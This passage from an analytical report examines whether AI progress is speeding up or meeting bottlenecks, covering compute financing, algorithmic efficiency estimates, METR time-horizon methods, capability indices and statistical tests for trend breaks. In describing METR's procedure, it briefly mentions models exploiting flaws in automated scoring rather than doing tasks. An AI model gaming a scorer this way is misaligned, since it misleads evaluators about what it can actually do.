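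Money could run out before any of these. A data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of power for computing, or around $30 billion per gigawatt if the gigawatts also include power for cooling and other overheads. Tripling OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts in one year would take roughly $115–145 billion of capital, and tripling it again would take three times as much.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how suppliers and lenders have helped finance Anthropic's compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed $34.5 billion of debt for chips and $15.2 billion for data centres. Broadcom promised to cover some of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support to the data centres. The largest block of supported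 chip debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unsupported part, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2026, since lenders accepted even the unsupported debt. It is less certain for later years, because the arrangement depends on a few rich suppliers, and the five largest cloud companies were on course to be spending more on capital projects by the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. A growing gap between the two interest rates in future deals would be an early sign of trouble.

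Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, examined several potential limits, including power and data, and found that each could probably be overcome (summarised in Epoch AI, 2026).

Customers have already run into shortages. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying users were hitting usage limits and outages. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put growth in the supply of AI output at three- to fourfold a year and growth in demand at about tenfold. Demand can outrun supply even while supply grows as fast as ever. The shortage becomes a bottleneck for capability only if it slows the growth of compute for research and training.

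That could happen without any slowdown in total compute. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training in 2025, down from a higher share the year before. If the earlier share was, say, 70%, research and training compute grew only 2.9-fold even though total compute quadrupled. Laboratories rarely publish this split, so it is probably the largest gap in the compute data.

### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

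Algorithms and compute have improved together, so a simple comparison of old and new models can't show how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues get around this with model families whose members share the same algorithms and training data and differ in compute. They assume

C = k · ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the capability gained per log unit of compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. (On their scale the first GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.) The estimate then takes three steps:

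1. Within each family b is constant, so the slope of capability against ln F gives k. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models each, give an average of 0.168.
2. For every model with known compute, b is C − k · ln F. Among frontier models it rose by 0.297 a year.
3. If C stays fixed while b rises by Δb, the compute required falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k), here exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

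So developers needed about a sixth as much compute each year to reach a given capability. The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b (95% interval) | Yearly compute saving (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12–0.48) | 5× (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05–0.47) | 4× (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24–0.49) | 20× (7–50) |

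A smaller k means that extra compute explains less of the observed progress, so algorithms must explain more. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, modest differences in k produce very large differences in the estimate. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it, which leaves a range of 1- to 50-fold. If they track the models with the best algorithms at each date rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate rises to 9-fold.

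Other estimates are lower but don't narrow the range much. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured capability by time horizon and found that a 1% increase in training compute raises the horizon by about 0.45%. At that rate, effective compute has to grow about 14-fold a year for horizons to double every seven months. Dividing out the growth in physical compute leaves about 3.5-fold a year for algorithms, with a 95% interval of 2- to 37-fold. The 2026 models of the research feedback loop used similar rates, 2.5- and 3-fold a year.

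### Why a doubled rate would not show

If efficiency growth doubled on the log scale, a 6-fold yearly saving would become 36-fold. Both values are within the estimate's range of 1 to 50, so the estimate is compatible with either.

This overstates the difficulty, because an error in k distorts every year in the same way and cancels out when someone compares two periods. The ratio of the new rate to the old one is the ratio of the two yearly rises in b. But the errors in b are large enough to hide a doubling of the rate.

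With the original LLaMA slope, the yearly rise in b is 0.30, give or take 0.18. If that estimate uses three years of evenly spaced models, one year of new models would give an error of about ±0.94, because the error of a fitted slope grows as the window gets shorter, in proportion to the window's length to the power −3/2. A doubling of the yearly rise would add only 0.30, and getting the error down to that size would take more than two years of new models.

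Poor disclosure of training compute makes this worse. If analysts' estimate for a new model is wrong by a factor of two, its b shifts by 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.12, which is about five months of normal progress. The method also assumes that k is the same at every scale, and Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to check this in detail. If new algorithms help large runs more than small ones, k changes over time and errors in k no longer cancel.

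A laboratory can do much better than this because it knows its own compute and can train an old recipe and a new one side by side. Outsiders can use the published estimates as long-run averages, but probably can't use them to confirm or rule out a takeoff in its first year.

### Falling prices are a different measure

The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster than the compute needed to train one. Epoch AI estimates that the price falls 9- to 900-fold per year, depending on the level of performance. Such figures don't measure algorithmic progress alone, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper, sellers accept lower margins, or engineers find better ways to serve many users at once.

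Price and training compute can even move in opposite directions. A developer might train a large model and then use its answers to train a small one that performs as well and costs a tenth as much to run. The price falls even though total training compute has risen. This technique is called distillation. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data because the compute of the final training run leaves out much of the compute needed to produce them.

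Lower running costs still matter for the research feedback loop. Between 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold and its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. That efficiency gain is much smaller than the headline price falls suggest.

### What a compute slowdown might do to time horizons

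If compute growth does slow, the effect on capability depends on whether algorithmic progress slows with it. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it does. Their model is the research equation from the previous section with compute for experiments, E, as the only research input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The model includes neither human nor AI labour, so it rules out a software-driven takeoff from the start. Once progress reaches a steady rate, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research compute.

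They estimated the proportion from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. They then took OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that and that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 at 50% reliability, and seven years later than the trend suggests at 80% reliability.

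The delay is longer at 80% because the milestone was originally due later. If growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would slip by one year, while one due in 2034 would slip by six.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with training compute in a nearly straight line, with a similar slope in both families, which supports the assumed link between effective compute and horizons. The check doesn't test the claim that algorithmic progress depends only on compute. The line also flattened slightly at the top, and when they allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

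They also tried adding human researchers to the model. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth still reduced horizon growth by about 45%, so human labour makes little difference, though AI labour could make a large one. In the same model, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about sevenfold a year to compensate. That figure assumes a weight of two thirds for labour. Ho and Whitfill's essay on the software explosion instead gives compute two thirds, which raises the required labour growth to about 60-fold a year. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, as one side of the elasticity dispute holds, no amount of labour growth would be enough.

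Events since then are hard to reconcile with strict proportionality. Up to 2025, horizons and OpenAI's research compute had grown at nearly the same rate. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026 is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so research compute would have had to grow about tenfold a year too. OpenAI's total compute only quadrupled in 2025, and a smaller share of it went to research than in 2024. Something else must explain most of the difference, such as AI labour, better training methods or a change in the tasks METR used.

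Compute would still matter even if algorithmic progress did not depend on it, because training also uses compute directly. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year while annual compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold, horizon growth would fall by about a quarter, compared with a half in the original model. The seven-year delay is a reasonable estimate if experiments are the only thing holding research back, but it is probably too long if AI labour can replace some of them.

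### The pattern that would show a bottleneck

Tight supply alone is weak evidence of a bottleneck. Growth in research and training compute must also slow at the laboratories whose models are improving more slowly. This drop in compute growth must begin before or together with the slowdown in capability, and it must be larger than the error in the estimates. If there is a bottleneck, k should stay the same within model families that share a training recipe, and laboratories with plenty of compute should slow down less than the others.

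By these standards, there was no compute bottleneck at the frontier in late 2026. Spending on compute was still growing three- to fourfold a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and capability growth was not slowing. A bottleneck is most likely to appear in 2027, when growth in the size of the largest site may stall.

Suppose capability growth does slow then. The bottleneck explanation would be wrong if research compute at the affected laboratories had kept growing at its old rate. It would also be wrong if k had fallen in newly trained families, which would indicate a plateau. It would be in serious doubt if new chips arrived, laboratories had time to train models on them, and capability growth still did not recover.

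## Reading the outputs: time horizons and capability indices

Any test for a plateau or a bottleneck also needs a trustworthy measure of capability. Time horizons and capability indices each reduce many test results to one number per model. Either measure can jump, speed up or level off for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The measurement has four steps:

1. Time people on the tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and usually gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts for the first version, 2,529 hours of work in all.
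2. Run the model on the same tasks, typically six to eight times each. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.
3. Fit a curve of success rate against task length.
4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is logistic, which means that success falls from near 100% to near 0% in an S shape as the logarithm of task length grows:

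P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 20% of the time on 5-hour tasks.

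These averages hide big differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, so estimating a horizon precisely requires many different tasks.

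The human times are rough too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% of times from individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, results on very short tasks affect the horizon for long ones. METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper and crossed 50% sooner. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Both horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% horizon is not a fully independent check on the 50% one, as METR (2026) acknowledges.

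### From seven months to 3.6

The original doubling time of seven months covered models from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. The doubling time depended on both the suite and the starting date:

| Models included | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old scores for models before 2023) |
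| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

So most of the drop from seven months comes from leaving out the early years, when horizons grew more slowly.

Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, which is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. METR's January figure for models since 2024 was already shorter. The two estimates use different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't show a slowdown, but the headline change from 7 months to 3.6 is not evidence that growth sped up during 2026 either.

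Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* also put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score) took up a sizable share of compute. By November, growth had not slowed.

The November update added tasks that take people much longer, as well as more open-ended ones. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. The old suite could not have supported that figure, since METR had warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

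Results were weaker on tasks that depend on judgement. Models failed to design evaluations that METR's staff found useful and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The 27-hour horizon is weak evidence of how well models do that kind of work.

### How an index compares models that took different tests

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

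score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope α is higher when the benchmark's questions are more similar in difficulty.

Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 27% on a hard one, and neither has taken the other's test. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let α be 2 for both benchmarks and set the easy one's difficulty at 1.

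Since σ(2) is 0.88, the third model is one unit above the easy benchmark. Its 12% puts it one unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 3. The other two capabilities follow, along with predictions for the missing scores (in brackets):

| | Easy benchmark (D = 1) | Hard benchmark (D = 3) | Capability C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | (5%) | 1.5 |
| Third model | 88% | 12% | 2.0 |
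| Model B | (95%) | 27% | 2.5 |

Model B is a full unit better than model A, despite its much lower score. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that is about the gap between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The real index estimates every C, D and α together by finding the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation uses no dates or compute figures, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time. Ho and colleagues nevertheless found a nearly straight line, with frontier models gaining about 0.55 units a year.

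They also found that capability predicts METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit):

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

With this conversion, a rise of 0.55 units a year corresponds to horizons growing about 7.6-fold a year, or doubling roughly every four months. So by late 2025, the index and the horizon showed AI improving at similar rates.

### How saturation can look like a plateau

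Suppose a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, and each later model is half a unit better than the last. With α = 2, the scores go 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98%, 99%. Capability rises steadily, but the score gains shrink from 23 points to about 1. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can stop scores from rising even earlier.

An index avoids this problem as long as it keeps adding benchmarks that are hard enough. But few models do well on new benchmarks at first, which Ho and colleagues think makes those benchmarks look harder than they are. The latest index values are therefore the most likely to change as more scores come in.

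Time horizon estimates become very uncertain near saturation, though they don't necessarily flatten, because few tasks are left that the best models fail. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would take more than a year to go from the low end to the high end.

The central estimate of 12 hours also depended on some debatable choices. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did extremely well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR had also just corrected an error in its fitting method, which cut recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, making the trend slightly less steep.

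A plateau can also appear because newer models haven't been measured. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. The old chart's last new point came in May 2026, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR listed several newer models without estimates. Anyone who treated that point as the frontier would have seen no growth until November.

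Harder tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. If horizons grew tenfold a year and task lengths had to keep pace, the cost of timing the same number of tasks would also grow tenfold a year. METR already relies heavily on estimates for long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

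### How a new set of tasks can look like faster progress

When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. For models since 2023, the estimated growth in time horizons rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year, although the models had not changed.

An analyst who kept GPT-4's old score and added GPT-5's new one would have seen a jump as well. The rise in GPT-5's horizon, from 138 to 214 minutes, equals about three and a half months of progress at the old rate. Likewise, comparing the 27-hour figure with earlier horizons requires the older models' results on the new tasks.

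Uncertainty about the human times affects the trend much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for failed human attempts, tasks that only one or two people had tried, and tasks that nobody had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

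Doubling times are stable because an error by a constant factor cancels out. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, which moves the line on a logarithmic plot up without changing its slope. Only an error that varies with task length can change the slope.

ErnestScribbler names one such error that the public data can't rule out: METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. Recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. For example, if the recorded time were proportional to the true time raised to the power 0.9, the published doubling time would be about 11% too long.

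The under-10% result is reassuring, but it covers errors in timing, not the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite, its estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%. The best evidence for telling the regimes apart is therefore the growth rate on a fixed set of tasks that is still hard enough for the newest models. Even that growth rate may not show what comes next. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and finds that they match past results equally well but disagree strongly about future ones.

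### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

Nguyen and Fithian found that a task's difficulty for an AI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human over most of the range, but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

This flat stretch can produce a false takeoff followed by a false slowdown. A model that gets slightly better within it can handle much longer tasks, so its time horizon rises sharply. Once the model reaches tasks of half an hour or more, the same improvement in ability adds much less to its horizon.

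This affects METR's chart less than one might expect, because METR's method assumes a straight-line relationship across the whole range, which smooths over the flat part. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons were. The chart may therefore work better as an ability index than as a literal record of task lengths.

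*BRIDGE* (2026) supports the overall straight-line relationship between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time. On METR's tasks, the fit had an R² of 0.81, and each unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26. This is compatible with a flat stretch, because the flat part covers only a small portion of the tasks' range, which runs from about a second to 30 hours.

The bigger uncertainty is about tasks longer than 30 hours. If a one-month task is barely harder than a one-week task, a small gain in ability could let models progress from one to the other, and the chart would show an explosion. But if difficulty rises steeply over that range, steady progress would look like a plateau. The relationship between length and difficulty could also differ for other kinds of task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming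 puzzles and cautions that the resulting horizons are specific to that benchmark and choice of human baseline.

### Checkable tasks and general progress

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and so do most benchmarks. Developers can therefore quickly improve models on the tasks that evaluators find easiest to score.

The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, which laboratories have explicitly targeted. A fourth, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no clear acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent training has not focused on the benchmark's setup, which gives models no external tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

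A single index can hide this unevenness. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If most new benchmarks test coding, the index will increasingly measure progress in coding.

The evidence from other fields is mixed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs grew at broadly similar exponential rates, though their lengths differed greatly. A critic quoted in Transformer replied that this is weak confirmation, because many of the task times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic too, and laboratories train hard for all of these benchmarks. That seems a fair objection to treating the domains as independent evidence, but it doesn't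 show that progress elsewhere is slower.

Kwa and colleagues tested this more directly by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. This is some evidence that the trend is not just a result of using clean tasks. However, the data end in early 2025, so they can't show whether the two rates have diverged since then.

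### Horizons on real company work

More recent data from inside AI companies show much shorter time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with OpenAI and Google data on how their staff's real tasks turn out. For the same models at 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

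Naam estimated 26.7 hours for the strongest model available on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts.

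Other evidence also supports the claim that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

But the size of Naam's gap depends a lot on the comparison. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success comes from converting ECI scores into horizons, not from a METR measurement. Such conversions greatly magnify errors. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, an error of 0.2 in capability changes the horizon by a factor of two.

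The longest horizon METR measured in November was 27 hours at 50% success. In 2025, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio was closer to a tenth. These ratios suggest an 80% horizon of roughly 2.7 to 5.4 hours, which is about 13 to 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, rather than 133 times.

Much of the remaining gap could come from whose time is measured. METR times outsiders who have never seen the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. A task that takes a contractor 2.7 to 5.4 hours might therefore take an experienced insider 9 to 65 minutes. OpenAI's 12-minute figure falls within that range, if it refers to the time its own staff would need. The 5 to 18 range comes from a small set of tasks, so this explanation is plausible, but the range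 is too uncertain to use as a firm correction.

The 80% threshold also penalises messy work heavily. If a tenth of a company's requests are impossible as written, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon.

The short internal horizons are still probably a better guide than METR's chart for deciding how much work to hand to an agent today. For telling the regimes apart, though, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing, because a constant gap leaves the growth rate unchanged.

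Naam's claim about slower growth is therefore more important, but it covers only about four months. At METR's rate, the horizon should have roughly doubled in that time, and a change in the mix of tasks could hide a doubling. As staff come to trust their agents, they may give them harder problems that would take a person just as long, so the success rate would rise less than the agents' ability. A company could test this by keeping a fixed set of real tasks and running each new model on it. If horizons on that set kept growing more slowly than METR's, benchmark trends would overstate progress on real work.

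## Testing whether the trend has changed, and how long that takes

Scores scatter around any trend, so two or three strong models in a row are weak evidence that the trend has changed. Showing that a change is larger than the scatter takes a minimum number of new models, however good the test is. Under favourable assumptions, at the rate companies release frontier models, a doubling in the pace of progress takes about half a year to detect and a halving takes about ten months, though real delays are often longer.

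### One line or two

The simplest test fits one straight line to all the scores, then fits separate lines to the scores before and after a suspected break. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have twice as many adjustable numbers. The *Chow test* checks whether they fit better by more than chance would explain:

F = [(RSS_all − RSS_before − RSS_after) / k] / [(RSS_before + RSS_after) / (N − 2k)]

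RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the line, N is the number of models, and k is how many adjustable numbers each line has. A straight line has two, its slope and its starting level.

Suppose the squared errors for 12 models add up to 45 with one trend line and 20 with two. F is then (25/2) / (20/8), or 5. If the analyst picked the break date in advance, F would exceed about 4.5 by chance only 5% of the time, so this result counts as a break.

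Analysts rarely pick the date in advance, though. They usually test every possible date and keep the one with the highest F statistic. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) describes a standard version of this search, which keeps at least 15% of the data on each side of the break. Testing more dates makes it more likely that noise will look like a break at one of them, so the threshold has to be higher. For this kind of search it is about 6 even in large samples, so an F of 5 is no longer enough.

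*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 models design machine-learning experiments. Its metric was the compute a human expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. This ratio doubled every 14 months up to December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since. With the break date fixed, the 95% interval for the new doubling time was 2.3 to 4.8 months. Choosing the date afresh for each resample of the data, to account for the search for a break, widened the interval to 1.7 to 5.0 months, still well below the earlier 14.

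The acceleration depends on the metric. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores with the expert's, ignoring compute, and on the same runs this measure doubled every 14.6 months with no acceleration. Both results can be right, because if scores rise slowly towards the end of a run, a slightly better researcher reaches the expert's final score much sooner but finishes only a little above it.

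Another check is to split the data at dates when nothing special happened. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a study of how the public responds to AI advances, tried this with each month of 2022. Four months contained milestones such as the launch of ChatGPT, and the other eight served as placebos. Splitting the data in February, a placebo month, improved the fit most, and the ChatGPT month ranked 11th of 12. A better fit after splitting at a famous date is therefore weak evidence that the trend changed then, until someone has tested ordinary dates too.

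Analysts can also charge a curve for every number it adjusts. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) does this:

BIC = N · ln(RSS/N) + p · ln N

Here p is the number of adjustable parameters, and a lower BIC is better. In the 12-model example, one line has a BIC of 20.8. Two lines with a searched date have five parameters (two slopes, two levels and the date) and a BIC of 18.6. BIC is therefore slightly better for two lines, but the Chow test with a searched date finds no break. These results are too close to settle whether the trend changed, and an analyst who is free to choose the test can report either answer.

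### Epoch AI's test on later models

Cross-validation is a tougher check. It fits each curve to the early data only and measures how well the curve predicts the results of later models. A curve that fits noise in the early data usually predicts badly.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study used this method on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. It compared eight curves for a score y at time t:

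| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump in level and one change of rate |
| Broken line | A straight line with one bend, if BIC favours it | One change of rate |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c · ln t) | A slowly rising rate |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A steadily rising rate |
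| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | A rising rate |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | A rate that grows by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t) | An infinite score at time t₀ |

For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on later models. It then repeated this, adding one model to the training data each time, until the data ran out. The main measure, chosen beforehand, was the error over the six months after each training cutoff.

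The first three measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. The reasoning split predicted best overall, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast as the others. A straight line best predicted the fourth measure, WeirdML V2. The agreement among the other three is reassuring because they have different weaknesses. For example, the uneven conversion from human time to difficulty that Fithian found could bend the trend in time horizons but not in the ECI.

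Epoch AI later updated the ECI result with data up to 1 September 2026. The reasoning frontier advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The two fitted lines are nearly 5 points apart at the release of o1-mini in September 2024, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

A breakpoint test that doesn't allow for a jump in scores can date a change too early. When Ho and colleagues ran a breakpoint test on their own capability scores, they found a bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. If the two segments of a fitted line have to meet, the line can't jump, so the best fit starts climbing before the jump does. Epoch AI's two lines, extended backwards, cross in February 2024, seven months before the jump. The early date may therefore come from the method, and that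 fit alone is not enough reason to look for a cause in April 2024.

### Why the growth law is still open

Epoch AI found that progress is faster than before, but did not establish which curve it now follows. To test how robust its ranking of the curves was, it repeated the comparison, leaving out one observation (or one block of daily data) each time. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these cases among the best performers. For each individual measure, several accelerating curves also did well.

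This leaves the question of takeoff open, because the rate of progress rose once and then stayed constant under the reasoning split, but is still rising under a quadratic or an exponential. Suppose progress is now 14 points a year, and one forecast holds that rate constant while another raises it by 4 points every year. The forecasts differ by half a point after six months, which is less than the usual scatter between models, and by 8 points after two years. Six-month predictions are therefore good for showing that an old trend has failed, but poor for telling which trend has replaced it.

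Time horizons have the same problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the data equally well. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average and the quadratic in November 2027, while the curve that levels off almost never reaches it. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data did not move the estimate of that date from the starting assumption.

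### The delay formula

A simple calculation gives the shortest time in which an outside observer could expect to detect a change in the trend. Suppose companies release n frontier models a year, evenly spaced, and each model's score differs from the true trend by a random error with standard deviation σ. At some date, the slope of the trend changes by Δ.

After T years there are nT new models. The standard error of their slope is σ divided by the square root of the sum of the squared distances, in time, from the middle of the window. For evenly spaced models, that sum is about nT × T²/12, so

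standard error = σ√12 / (√n · T^(3/2))

The change shows once it is as large as z standard errors, where z is usually 2. Setting Δ equal to z standard errors and solving for T gives

T ≈ (zσ√12 / (Δ√n))^(2/3)

With σ = 2 points, n = 6 and z = 2, consider an index that has been gaining 15 points a year. If that rate doubles, it changes by 15 points a year, and T is 0.377^(2/3) = 0.52 years, or about 6 months. If the rate halves, it changes by only 7.5 points a year, and T is about 10 months.

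The exponent makes the delay hard to shorten. Halving the noise shortens it by 37%, but doubling the number of models shortens it by only 21%. Some sources of noise also matter less than they might seem. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about human completion times widens the intervals around METR's horizons by 14%, which would lengthen the delay by about 9% if all the extra error were independent.

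The formula assumes that the analyst knows the break date and the earlier slope, and that the errors of different models are independent. It also gives the point at which a real change has just an even chance of passing the test, because the measured slope will be too low half the time. Dropping these assumptions makes a big difference:

| Assumption | Doubling (+15 a year) | Halving (−7.5 a year) |
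|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 6 months | 10 months |
| 80% chance of detection, not 50% | 8 months | 13 months |
| Break date searched for (z of about 3) | 8 months | 13 months |
| Errors so correlated that six models are worth three | 8 months | 13 months |
| All three of these together | 12 months | 19 months |

A short baseline adds further delay. With only one year of data before the change, the basic delay for detecting a halving rises from 10 months to 13.

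An analyst can detect a change sooner by assuming that the trend bent without jumping, so that the new line starts where the old one ended. This shortens the delay by 37%, to about 4 months for a doubling of the rate. But under this assumption, a single jump, like the one in September 2024, looks like a lasting rise in the rate.

Compared with real data, 2 points seems a cautious value for σ. The Epoch AI update has 13 record-setting reasoning models in 21 months, about 7.5 a year, and they scatter around their line by about 1.2 points. With those values, a doubling would show in about 4 months and a halving in about 7. However, each model's score is also uncertain. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and the errors of neighbouring models are probably related because they are scored on many of the same tests.

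Scores also take time to arrive. METR says it may not have measurements for some time after a release and may skip some releases.

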